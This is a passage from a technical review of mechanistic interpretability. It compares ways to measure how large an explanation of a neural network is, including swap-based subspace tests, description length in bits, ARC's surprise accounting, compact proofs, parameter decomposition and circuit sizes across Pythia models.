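Makelov and colleagues call the first result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and consider the evidence weak. They would count the direction in the MLP block as a failure to find the variable, because it flipped only 4.2% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely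 changes the answer alone. Both points are reasonable, but a researcher who required high swap accuracy would not have accepted this direction.

The reply also argues that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron produces the entire effect, but Wu and colleagues calculate that its direction keeps only 20% of that effect after the removal. They get this figure by using the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as the swap formula requires, it keeps the full effect. But then the misleading direction passes too, because the output depends on only one direction and both vectors reduce to it. So the test can't tell the third neuron's direction from the misleading one in this network, with or without rescaling.

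They argue more broadly that activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so a good representation will often have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's coordinates would make the misleading direction the faithful one. In a transformer, though, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the boundaries between components matter, and counting components always assumes that they do.

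### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose the simpler check of comparing the learned swap with a swap of the whole activation. Swapping the whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits at that point. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others push the output the opposite way.

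In their example, the second input changes the activation by (1, 0), and the output rises equally fast along both axes. Swapping the whole activation raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole activation because swapping along it also moves the activation along the second axis, which the second input didn't change. The larger effect therefore doesn't make that direction a purer version of the variable.

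The usual DAS training loss rewards larger effects, so it favors such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, just before the output, DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation on almost all of their tasks. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction moved the output three times as far as the whole activation did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole swap instead, most of the excess disappeared. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* found that even its faithful direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, lowering the logit difference by 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

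Their analysis also implies that some low dimension counts are unavoidable. If a task always has the same two answers, the logit difference depends almost entirely on one direction just before the output. Swapping that direction then has about the same effect as swapping everything, however the model arrived at its answer, so a count of one there is little evidence about the mechanism. But with 20 possible names in the IOI task, no single direction matched the full effect in any of the models they tested.

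### Maps that are too flexible

DAS only rotates the activation space, so each coordinate it swaps is a weighted sum of the original ones. A model might represent a variable in a more complicated way, for example as a position on a curve. Researchers can look for such variables by replacing the rotation with a nonlinear map that they can reverse after the swap.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations, so the map can identify the input. Another is that for every possible output, some activation leads the rest of the network to produce it. The map can then calculate the algorithm's answer itself and select an activation that produces it. The formal definition also requires the network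 and the algorithm to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

Their experiments show that this problem also arises in practice. Nonlinear maps reached 100% swap accuracy on the IOI task in randomly initialized language models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient, so a map's complexity may provide information that accuracy alone does not.

Sutter and colleagues note that restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem, but requires assuming that models represent variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues found that even DAS, which uses a linear map, could raise swap accuracy in a random network if the network's hidden layers were far larger than its input.

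Arad and colleagues report that, in the later competition on the benchmark, nonlinear methods substantially improved the results for finding variables. The variables could be partly nonlinear, or the more flexible maps could be computing more of the result themselves. Running the same methods on randomly initialized models would help distinguish these explanations. The freedom to choose any map is especially damaging for dimension counts, because a flexible enough map could pack a complicated variable into a single coordinate.

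### Control without an explanation of the computation

When the map is restricted and the result is tested on new inputs, a low dimension count is good evidence of where researchers can control a variable. It does not show how the model computes the variable or how later components use it.

A description with few dimensions can omit many components, as the position of the repeated name in IOI shows. In their reply, Wu and colleagues found that one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had a swap accuracy of about 70%. When they looked for the same variable in the outputs of that layer's attention heads, each head had a swap accuracy of 0% by itself, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. The variable has one dimension in the stream because the heads' outputs add up there, but an account of how the model computes it has to include many heads. Similarly, in the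 helix account of addition, nine values represent a number, but thousands of neurons take part in adding two numbers.

Even perfect control may not identify the variable correctly. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of the language model BERT that decides whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. For example, "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". They found a 256-dimensional subspace that seemed to record whether the first word implies the second, with a swap accuracy of 100%. But a second rotation split this subspace into separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of 98%. The model had stored the two words but had not yet computed the relation between them. When they tried the same split on the small network that compares pairs of objects, accuracy stayed near chance, so that network had computed whether the objects matched.

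## How long is an explanation in bits?

Neurons, features and dimensions are different units, so counts of them are hard to compare. Description length, the number of bits needed to send an explanation, puts them on a common scale. One bit answers one yes-or-no question. Picking one item out of 8 takes 3 bits, and picking one out of N takes log₂ N bits.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the explanation with the smallest total length. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give its two-part form, which amounts to:

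description length = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors

Suppose an explanation predicts which of two names a model will choose on 1,000 IOI sentences. Correcting its errors takes about 286 bits if it is wrong on 5% of the sentences, and about 81 bits if it is wrong on 1%. Adding detail to reduce the error rate from 5% to 1% is therefore justified if the detail takes up to 205 extra bits, or up to 205,000 for a million sentences. Counting bits gives researchers a reason to stop adding components at a particular point, which a conventional faithfulness target does not, but that point depends on how many examples the explanation has to cover.

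### The cost of naming a circuit

The simplest explanation is a list of components. Naming a set of k components out of N takes:

bits = log₂ [N! / (k! (N − k)!)]

The expression in brackets is the number of possible sets. For example, there are 6 ways to choose 2 components out of 4, so naming one of these pairs takes about 2.6 bits.

Li and Subramani's task circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain an average of 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons, or 226 of 425,984 features (16,384 for each of 26 layers). By this formula, naming the neurons takes about 18,300 bits and naming the features about 2,800. There are ten times as many neurons as features to name, but naming them takes only 6.6 times as many bits, because each feature takes 12 bits and each neuron 8. A dictionary four times as large would add 2 bits per feature, or about 450 in total if the circuit still had 226 features.

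Measuring circuits in bits also flattens the curve of circuit sizes. Elimadi's standard model needed 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 edges for 85%, 90% and 95% faithfulness. Naming those edges takes about 6,400, 17,500 and 32,500 bits, so a 16-fold increase in edges is only a fivefold increase in bits. Once a circuit includes more than half of the graph's edges, the number of bits falls. Naming all 32,491 edges takes almost none, because "every edge" is a complete description, so a short description doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism.

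### What the receiver already has

These figures assume that the receiver has both the model and the feature dictionary. If the receiver has only the model, the comparison reverses. The neurons are part of the model, so naming them is still enough, but the sender has to supply the features. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 2,304 numbers each. At 8 bits per number, 226 features take about 8.3 million bits. A receiver without the model also needs its 2.6 billion weights, and the choice between neurons and features then hardly affects the total.

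| The receiver already has | 2,242 neurons | 226 features |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the dictionary | 18,300 bits | 2,800 bits |
| The model only | 18,300 bits | 8.3 million bits |
| Neither | about 21 billion bits | about 21 billion bits |

The sender could instead send the whole dictionary once and use it for many explanations. At 8 bits per number, the dictionary takes about 16 billion bits. Each circuit then saves about 15,500 bits, so the savings would equal the size of the dictionary after roughly a million circuits.

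There may be a way to send it in fewer bits. Donoway and colleagues describe prequential coding, in which the sender and receiver start with identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. The sender encodes each training label using the current model's predictions, so a label with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit. Both sides then train on that label before moving to the next one. They end up with identical trained models without sending any weights. Similarly, a receiver with the right training text and code could rebuild the SAEs from scratch, which would take few bits but a lot of computation.

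A receiver who has the model can reproduce its answers by running it, without any explanation. The 18,300 bits only identify the neurons that matter for the task. We also can't calculate the second part of the code for these circuits, because Li and Subramani didn't test how well each set reproduces the answers by itself. For the feature circuits, sending the SAE errors at 8 bits per number would take about 480,000 bits for every token.

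A person would also need to know what each component does. If each description took 100 bits, the neurons would need another 224,200 bits and the features another 22,600, which would bring the gap back to almost tenfold.

### The sparsest dictionary is not the shortest code

Researchers usually train SAEs to use as few active features as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that they should minimize description length instead. In their scheme, the sender transmits the feature activations for every token and, once, the decoder that turns them back into the model's activations. Among SAEs with an error below a chosen limit, the MDL-SAE is the one with the shortest total description. The decoder's cost is fixed, so with enough data the activations dominate. A rough upper limit on their cost per token is:

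bits per token = L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each feature's strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. Reducing L₀ usually requires a larger dictionary to keep the same accuracy, so naming each active feature takes more bits.

For example, one SAE for GPT-2 small has 65 active features per token out of 25,000. With 7 bits for each feature's strength, this takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits at the same precision. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active, but naming it would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied the bits for the feature's strength by the bits for naming it instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest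 code, but it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

The comparison also leaves out the decoder, which would take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The SAE saves about 4,000 bits per token compared with sending the activations directly, so the savings exceed the decoder's size only after about 39,000 tokens. SAE training uses far more tokens than that, but a study of a few hundred IOI sentences uses fewer.

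Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had features that looked like whole digits from the training data, while the densest had small fragments that were hard to interpret. The SAE with the shortest code was in between, and its features resembled pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

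Description length can also help decide when an SAE should split features into more specific ones. Suppose features A and B are each active 10% of the time. The SAE could represent them as two features, or as three that are never active together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average. But if A and B are independent, the three-feature version takes 0.95 bits per token to send, compared with 0.94 for the two-feature version. If A and B are active together 8% of the time, the three-feature version takes only 0.69 bits, so splitting is worthwhile.

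A short code is not necessarily readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person can understand each feature on its own. They searched for the shortest code only on the digit images. The GPT-2 figures illustrate the formula, but they don't show which SAE is best for a language model. Other researchers use description length as an objective for splitting a model's weights.

### Surprise accounting

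The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, uses bits to measure how well an explanation accounts for a network's behavior. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The first term counts the patterns the explanation relies on that could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behavior would still be by chance. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits.

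ARC's example is a network of logic gates with 8 true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves of the network each combine the same inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The table shows how the surprise changes as the explanation includes more patterns.

| Patterns in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
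|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also how the NOT gates match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also how the AND and OR gates match | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each output is like a coin flip and has a surprise of 1 bit. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, which reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates in the two halves makes them somewhat more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Adding this pattern makes the bottom half the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

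The third row shows the risk of building an explanation one piece at a time. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves only slightly more, so it looks almost useless, but it is essential to the final explanation. A search that stopped when the total leveled off would have ended with 107 bits instead of 23.

"Always TRUE" describes all 256 outputs in far fewer than 23 bits, but it doesn't explain why these particular gates produce them. Similarly, "the sum of the two numbers" is a very short description of a language model's correct answers to addition problems, but it leaves out how the model computes them.

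ARC's definition allows long explanations. If a network has memorized a set of facts, a lookup table is an adequate explanation unless another explanation has lower total surprise. The same would apply to a large collection of partial rules. A long list therefore doesn't by itself show that researchers have missed a compact mechanism. To show that, they would have to find a shorter explanation that accounts for the behavior equally well.

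### Compact proofs

ARC's calculation assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated until someone notices a pattern, but a proof can't make that assumption. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of small transformers to prove that a model has at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes to compute the guarantee.

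Researchers trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP blocks, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
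| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column is the number of free parameters that remain if the explanation's assumptions about the model are correct.

The first proof covers all 16.8 million sequences and needs no explanation of how the model works. For the second, Gross and colleagues proved that the model gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler versions of it right, each with at most three distinct numbers. The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower.

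The third proof is shorter because it considers some parts of the model separately and assumes the worst case for each. Suppose one part contributes 5 to the correct answer's lead when the last number is low and 1 when it is high, while another part contributes 1 and 5. The total is always 6, but adding the two separate minimums guarantees only 2. When Gross and colleagues used even cruder bounds for some parts, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 28%. The proof didn't become noticeably shorter, because they had found no quick way to check how the model copies numbers.

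The guarantee depends on the quality of the explanation as well as the length of the proof. Some proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, the size of the number. These proofs tended to give better guarantees for models whose attention was closer to this form.

Proof length and description length are different measures. "Try every input" is a short instruction, but carrying it out takes 2⁴⁷ operations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this amount of computation as a measure of how simple an explanation is, and presents compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations from any source.

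### Testing two rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations of the same network. They trained 100 small networks to combine two reorderings of five items into one. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their program takes the network's weights and a string that labels each neuron with its proposed role. It then works as follows:

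1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads in the idealized network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's outputs could differ.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this difference.

The real network must be right on every input counted in step 4, even if the labels are wrong. The idealized network in the explanation treats all inputs symmetrically, so step 2 requires only one run. The whole calculation was three times as fast as checking every input.

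The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which did not match the explanation. An earlier explanation by other researchers gave no useful guarantee for any network. Ablation-style experiments had seemed to support that explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which it could not be correct. A good guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is weaker evidence against it because the proof may be more pessimistic than necessary.

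### How small errors add up

The main obstacle to longer-range use of these proofs is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. In the models that find the largest number, attention depends on a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues could safely approximate the finished product by its largest component, which was about 620 times as large as the next. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. To avoid this, they had to multiply the matrices out, which makes the proof longer.

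More layers make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the limit on the error grows:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the most a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each of 12 layers adds a new error of 0.01, the upper bound on the final error is about 41. The actual errors might mostly cancel and stay small, but a proof must show why, and there may be no short way to do so.

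The same paper proposes a way to automate the proofs, which researchers had previously written by hand. The method starts from a crosscoder, a single feature dictionary that reconstructs activations in many layers at once. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the errors were too large for any useful guarantee about the whole model, although the limits were informative within a single MLP layer. Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. Penalizing this during training raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

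Another option is to make a guarantee about fewer inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on how attention in pretrained transformers can change when one input changes slightly. These limits can show that a head keeps attending mostly to the same tokens, but only for inputs close to the original.

ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks because they must account for every possible interaction between parts, including those irrelevant to the behavior. For the models that find the largest number, ARC estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst, and got much closer to the true accuracy. But finding a pattern that ARC missed could overturn this estimate. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC now wants methods whose predictions are provably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling.

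### Every length depends on a language

A suitable code can make almost any explanation short. If the sender and receiver agree in advance that "0" stands for a particular set of 2,242 neurons, naming that set takes one bit. A more realistic code might use the fact that all the neurons are in one half of the layers, so that naming them takes about 16,100 bits instead of 18,300.

A standard theorem limits this freedom for general-purpose programming languages. The shortest descriptions of the same thing in two such languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between them, whatever is being described. The choice of language therefore hardly matters for very long descriptions. But a translator could easily take thousands of bits, which is a lot compared with the 15,500-bit difference between the neuron and feature circuits. The codes in this section are also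 much more restricted than programming languages, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

Each method involves similar choices. Donoway and colleagues note that the length of a prequential code depends on the training method and the order of the examples. The 23-bit figure for the logic network depends on treating each pair of gates as equally likely to match or not. The length of a proof depends on how researchers translate an informal explanation into a calculation.

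Comparisons in bits are most informative when both explanations use the same code and the difference is large. No sensible way of counting operations would reverse a four-million-fold difference between two proofs. A 6.6-fold difference between two circuits is much less secure, since it reverses if the receiver needs a copy of the features.

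## How much of a model's weights does one prediction use?

A list of neurons or features describes activations, which are the results of a computation. The weights determine how the model gets those results. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts and looks for the few that matter on each input. Like the two-part code, it follows the principle of minimum description length, but its goal is a short description of the weights the model uses.

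A weight matrix turns one vector of activations into another. The recent versions of the method write each matrix as a sum of subcomponents, which are matrices of rank one. A subcomponent consists of two vectors, v and u, and does the following to an incoming activation x:

output = (v · x) u

The subcomponent adds u to the matrix's output in proportion to how far x extends along v. If x doesn't extend along v, the subcomponent adds nothing, so removing it makes no difference on that input. A matrix can be written as such a sum in endless ways, so researchers use training to find subcomponents of which each token needs only a few.

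### Three versions of the method

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. Each of their components was a complete set of weights for the network, so a single component could span several layers. They trained the components P to meet three requirements:

1. **The components add up to the original weights θ.** The loss is the mean squared difference, (θ − ΣP)².
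2. **A few components reproduce the output.** For each input, the method gives every component an attribution score and builds a network from the top k. The loss is the difference between that network's output and the original's.
3. **Each component is simple.** The loss is Σ|λ|ᵖ, where λ runs over the singular values of the matrices in the active components and p is between 0 and 1. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values that aren't zero, so this loss approximates the total rank.

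The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. But every component takes as much memory as the whole network, so the method is impractical for larger models.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these components with rank-one subcomponents, and replaced attribution scores with a second network that learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token. To test the predictions, the method weakens the supposedly unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and checks whether the output changes.

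Random tests rarely find the most damaging combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, was the first version to decompose a full language model.

### What the training rewards

The second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. During a test, the subcomponent runs at this strength:

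strength = g + (1 − g) r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can run at any strength, so fully or partly removing any combination of unimportant subcomponents must not change the output much. Removing different combinations also exposes subcomponents whose effects would cancel if a test removed them all at once.

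Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation | D for randomly chosen values of r | 0.5 |
| Adversarial ablation | D for the most damaging values of r that a search finds | 0.5 |
| Importance | Σ gᵖ per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + F) per token | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | mean of (W − Σ uvᵀ)² | 10,000,000 |

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from the original model's. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings Σ gᵖ closer to a count of the important subcomponents. F is one subcomponent's gᵖ summed over the whole batch of text. The last loss keeps the subcomponents' sum close to the original matrix W.

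The frequency loss discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent matters on 500 of 1,000 tokens, and we could split it into two that each matter on 250. Splitting it would leave the importance loss unchanged but lower the total frequency loss from 4.48 to 3.99.

Without the ablation losses, a decomposition could contain a separate part for every training example, each giving the right output only on its own example. Keeping only the important part would then reproduce the model's output perfectly without describing how the model works. Such a decomposition fails once the other parts may be switched on too, because they interfere.

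An unlimited search would be too strict, though. Suppose 10,000 unused subcomponents each change a logit by 0.01, half of them upward and half downward. Their effects cancel, but removing only the downward ones would raise the logit by 50. To limit this problem, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the decomposition with a search that must use the same values of r for every example in a batch.

### 205 subcomponents per token

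The researchers trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on a large collection of text. They then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million weights, but not its token vectors. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 remained live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 of these per token, or 2.1%.

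Some subcomponents are nearly always in use. Two in one attention layer matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and together they make several heads attend to recent text. Others are more specific, such as one that responds to the word "it".

The short account is less accurate than the model:

| What runs | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
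| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the correct next token gets about 20% less probability on a typical prediction. This is equivalent to losing 88% of the training compute, because late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of compute.

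The roughly 9,800 subcomponents labeled unimportant for an average token still contribute something together, since the loss in the last three rows improves as more of them are switched back on. The long tails in circuit counts are similar.

Adversarial searches do far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160- and 320-step searches made the predictions worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a better decomposition could withstand much more than this, though they don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible search.

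### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, using either parameter decomposition (their method) or transcoders, and measured how much the loss increased. For the same number of active units, parameter decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each block's output. This was true whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP block, or all the numbers in the active units.

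But parameter decomposition had the advantage of training on the model's final predictions. It lost its lead when the transcoders were trained on them too. Transcoders with 16 active features per layer then raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for parameter decomposition.

However, these transcoders were sensitive to errors in their inputs. During training, each one received activations from the original model. When each instead received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss increased by 2.9 to 3.5. With parameter decomposition, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had not simply learned to imitate each block.

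The number of live subcomponents also depends less on the researchers' choices than the number of live transcoder features does. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. Every run had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents under a second definition of "live", which requires a subcomponent to activate at least once per million tokens. The number of live transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

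The subcomponents themselves are less reproducible than their number. When the researchers changed only the random seed and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run, the average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. The runs therefore divided the weights in related but different ways.

### Pronouns and brackets

The 205 subcomponents per token support the model's whole range of predictions. To find those behind one word, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and relearned their importance on a single prompt, rewarding only the probability of that word. They did this with and without an adversarial search. The table counts a subcomponent once for each token position where the circuit uses it.

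| Prediction | Probability in the model | Circuit size with adversarial search | Circuit size without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 0.586 | 150 | 6 |
| "his" after "The prince lost" | 0.512 | 160 | 6 |
| Closing angle bracket after "< u , v" | 0.547 | 158 | 14 |

The six subcomponents for "her" form two paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other responds to the verb by making a pronoun more likely. With everything else removed, the six give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. But a short adversarial search over the remaining subcomponents reduces it to less than 0.0005, because the six can't suppress other paths that lead to different words. The circuit of 150 is also incomplete, since such a search reduces its probability for "her" to 0.443.

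The bracket example gives evidence that doesn't rely on an adversarial search. Removing one layer's attention-output subcomponents from the intact model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needs them. Yet when only the 158-part circuit was running, removing the same subcomponents left the probability at almost 1. A circuit can therefore pass the usual test without parts that the model depends on. The researchers say in their forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits.

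The 25-fold difference between 150 and 6 probably overstates the effect of the adversarial search. The penalty on circuit size was 1.0 in the search that found 6 subcomponents and 0.09 in the one that found 150. For the bracket circuits, the penalties were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, and the difference was 11-fold. The count of 150 is also not definitive, because there is no agreed standard for how thorough the adversarial search should be.

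Changing "princess" to "prince" replaced much of the larger circuit. The two circuits share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, so explaining both predictions takes 215 in total.

### Adding up the subcomponents

A subcomponent of an attention matrix, which has 768 rows and 768 columns, takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers to specify. One from an MLP matrix takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 205 subcomponents for an average token therefore take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28.3 million in the original matrices. An account that covers every token would include all 9,972 live subcomponents, which take between 15 and 38 million numbers.

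The total depends on how many subcomponents belong to attention matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues report that 386 of the 848 live subcomponents in layer 1 do. For the other layers, we can use the maximum they allowed, 3,072 attention subcomponents per layer.

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Used per token | Millions of numbers in live subcomponents | Millions of numbers in original matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
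| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 7.2–14.2 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 3.0–7.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 6.3–13.3 | 7.1 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 | 18.8–37.4 | 28.3 |

Layer 1 shrinks to a third of its original size, but layer 0 gets longer even in the most favorable case. If every layer had the same mix as layer 1, the total would be 27.8 million, almost the same size as the original. With the lower count of 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents, it would be 18 to 20 million, about a third smaller than the original. A pattern shared by many subcomponents might shorten the total further. But short accounts of individual tokens don't necessarily add up to an account shorter than the network.

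These totals also leave out the rule for choosing which subcomponents to use. Once the choice is made, listing the 205 chosen from 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits per token. To make the choice for new text, Bushnaq and colleagues use their second network, which has about 540 million weights by the dimensions they report, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to explain. A simpler rule may exist, but a complete account would have to include some rule for choosing.

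### What the method minimizes

None of the five losses directly penalizes the number of live subcomponents. The frequency loss can even increase it, because it favors two specialized subcomponents over one that does both jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues also have an optional step that groups subcomponents from different matrices into larger components, and it minimizes a description length:

cost = Σ (times used) × (log₂ k + α × rank)

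Here k is the number of groups and α sets how much the size of a group matters. The formula leaves out the length of the message describing the groups themselves, because that message is sent only once and its length becomes negligible over enough text. That makes sense for comparing ways to describe many predictions, but it omits the length that matters most when we ask whether the whole account is shorter than the network.

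They also stress that a short list of weights is only a proxy for their goal, a short description of the computation. Two simple subcomponents can still interact in complicated ways through an MLP block's nonlinear function. They don't have a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so they use the rank limit and the frequency loss as substitutes, without claiming that these are the best available. Their circuits show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but a circuit alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

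A commenter on their forum post questioned whether the method relies too heavily on each part mattering for only a few tokens, since the most important mechanisms may be active on many. The method can find such mechanisms, since it found two attention subcomponents that matter on almost every token. But the frequency loss penalizes these widely used mechanisms more heavily each time the model uses them, so training may break up one that would be easier to understand whole.

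## Does explanation size grow with the model and the breadth of the task?

Bushnaq and colleagues' counts come from a model with 67 million parameters, while many open models now have billions. If circuits grow in proportion to the model, those in large models will be too big for anyone to read. A circuit might also have to grow whenever researchers widen the task to cover more kinds of input.

Researchers report a circuit's size as a number of edges or as a share of the model's edges, and the number can rise while the share falls. Every component can read from every earlier one, so the number of possible edges grows with roughly the square of the number of components. A model with 100 components has about 5,000 edges, and one with 1,000 has about 500,000. If the circuit for a task has 500 edges in the first model and 5,000 in the second, the number of edges grows tenfold, but the share falls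 from 10% to 1%.

### Copying in five Pythia models

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured both quantities in five Pythia models. In their main task, the prompt contains five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word.

They searched for circuits with ACDC, which discards edges whose effect is below a chosen threshold. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a control condition that mixed the bands. They used three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

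| Model | Heads and MLP blocks | Possible edges | Average circuit | Share of edges | Accuracy kept | Edges at a threshold of 0.00063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 54 | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% | 84% | 590 |
| Pythia-160M | 156 | 11,467 | 1,407 | 12.3% | 96% | 1,396 |
| Pythia-410M | 408 | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 98% | 2,073 |
| Pythia-1B | 144 | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% | 94% | 1,425 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 90% | 2,097 |

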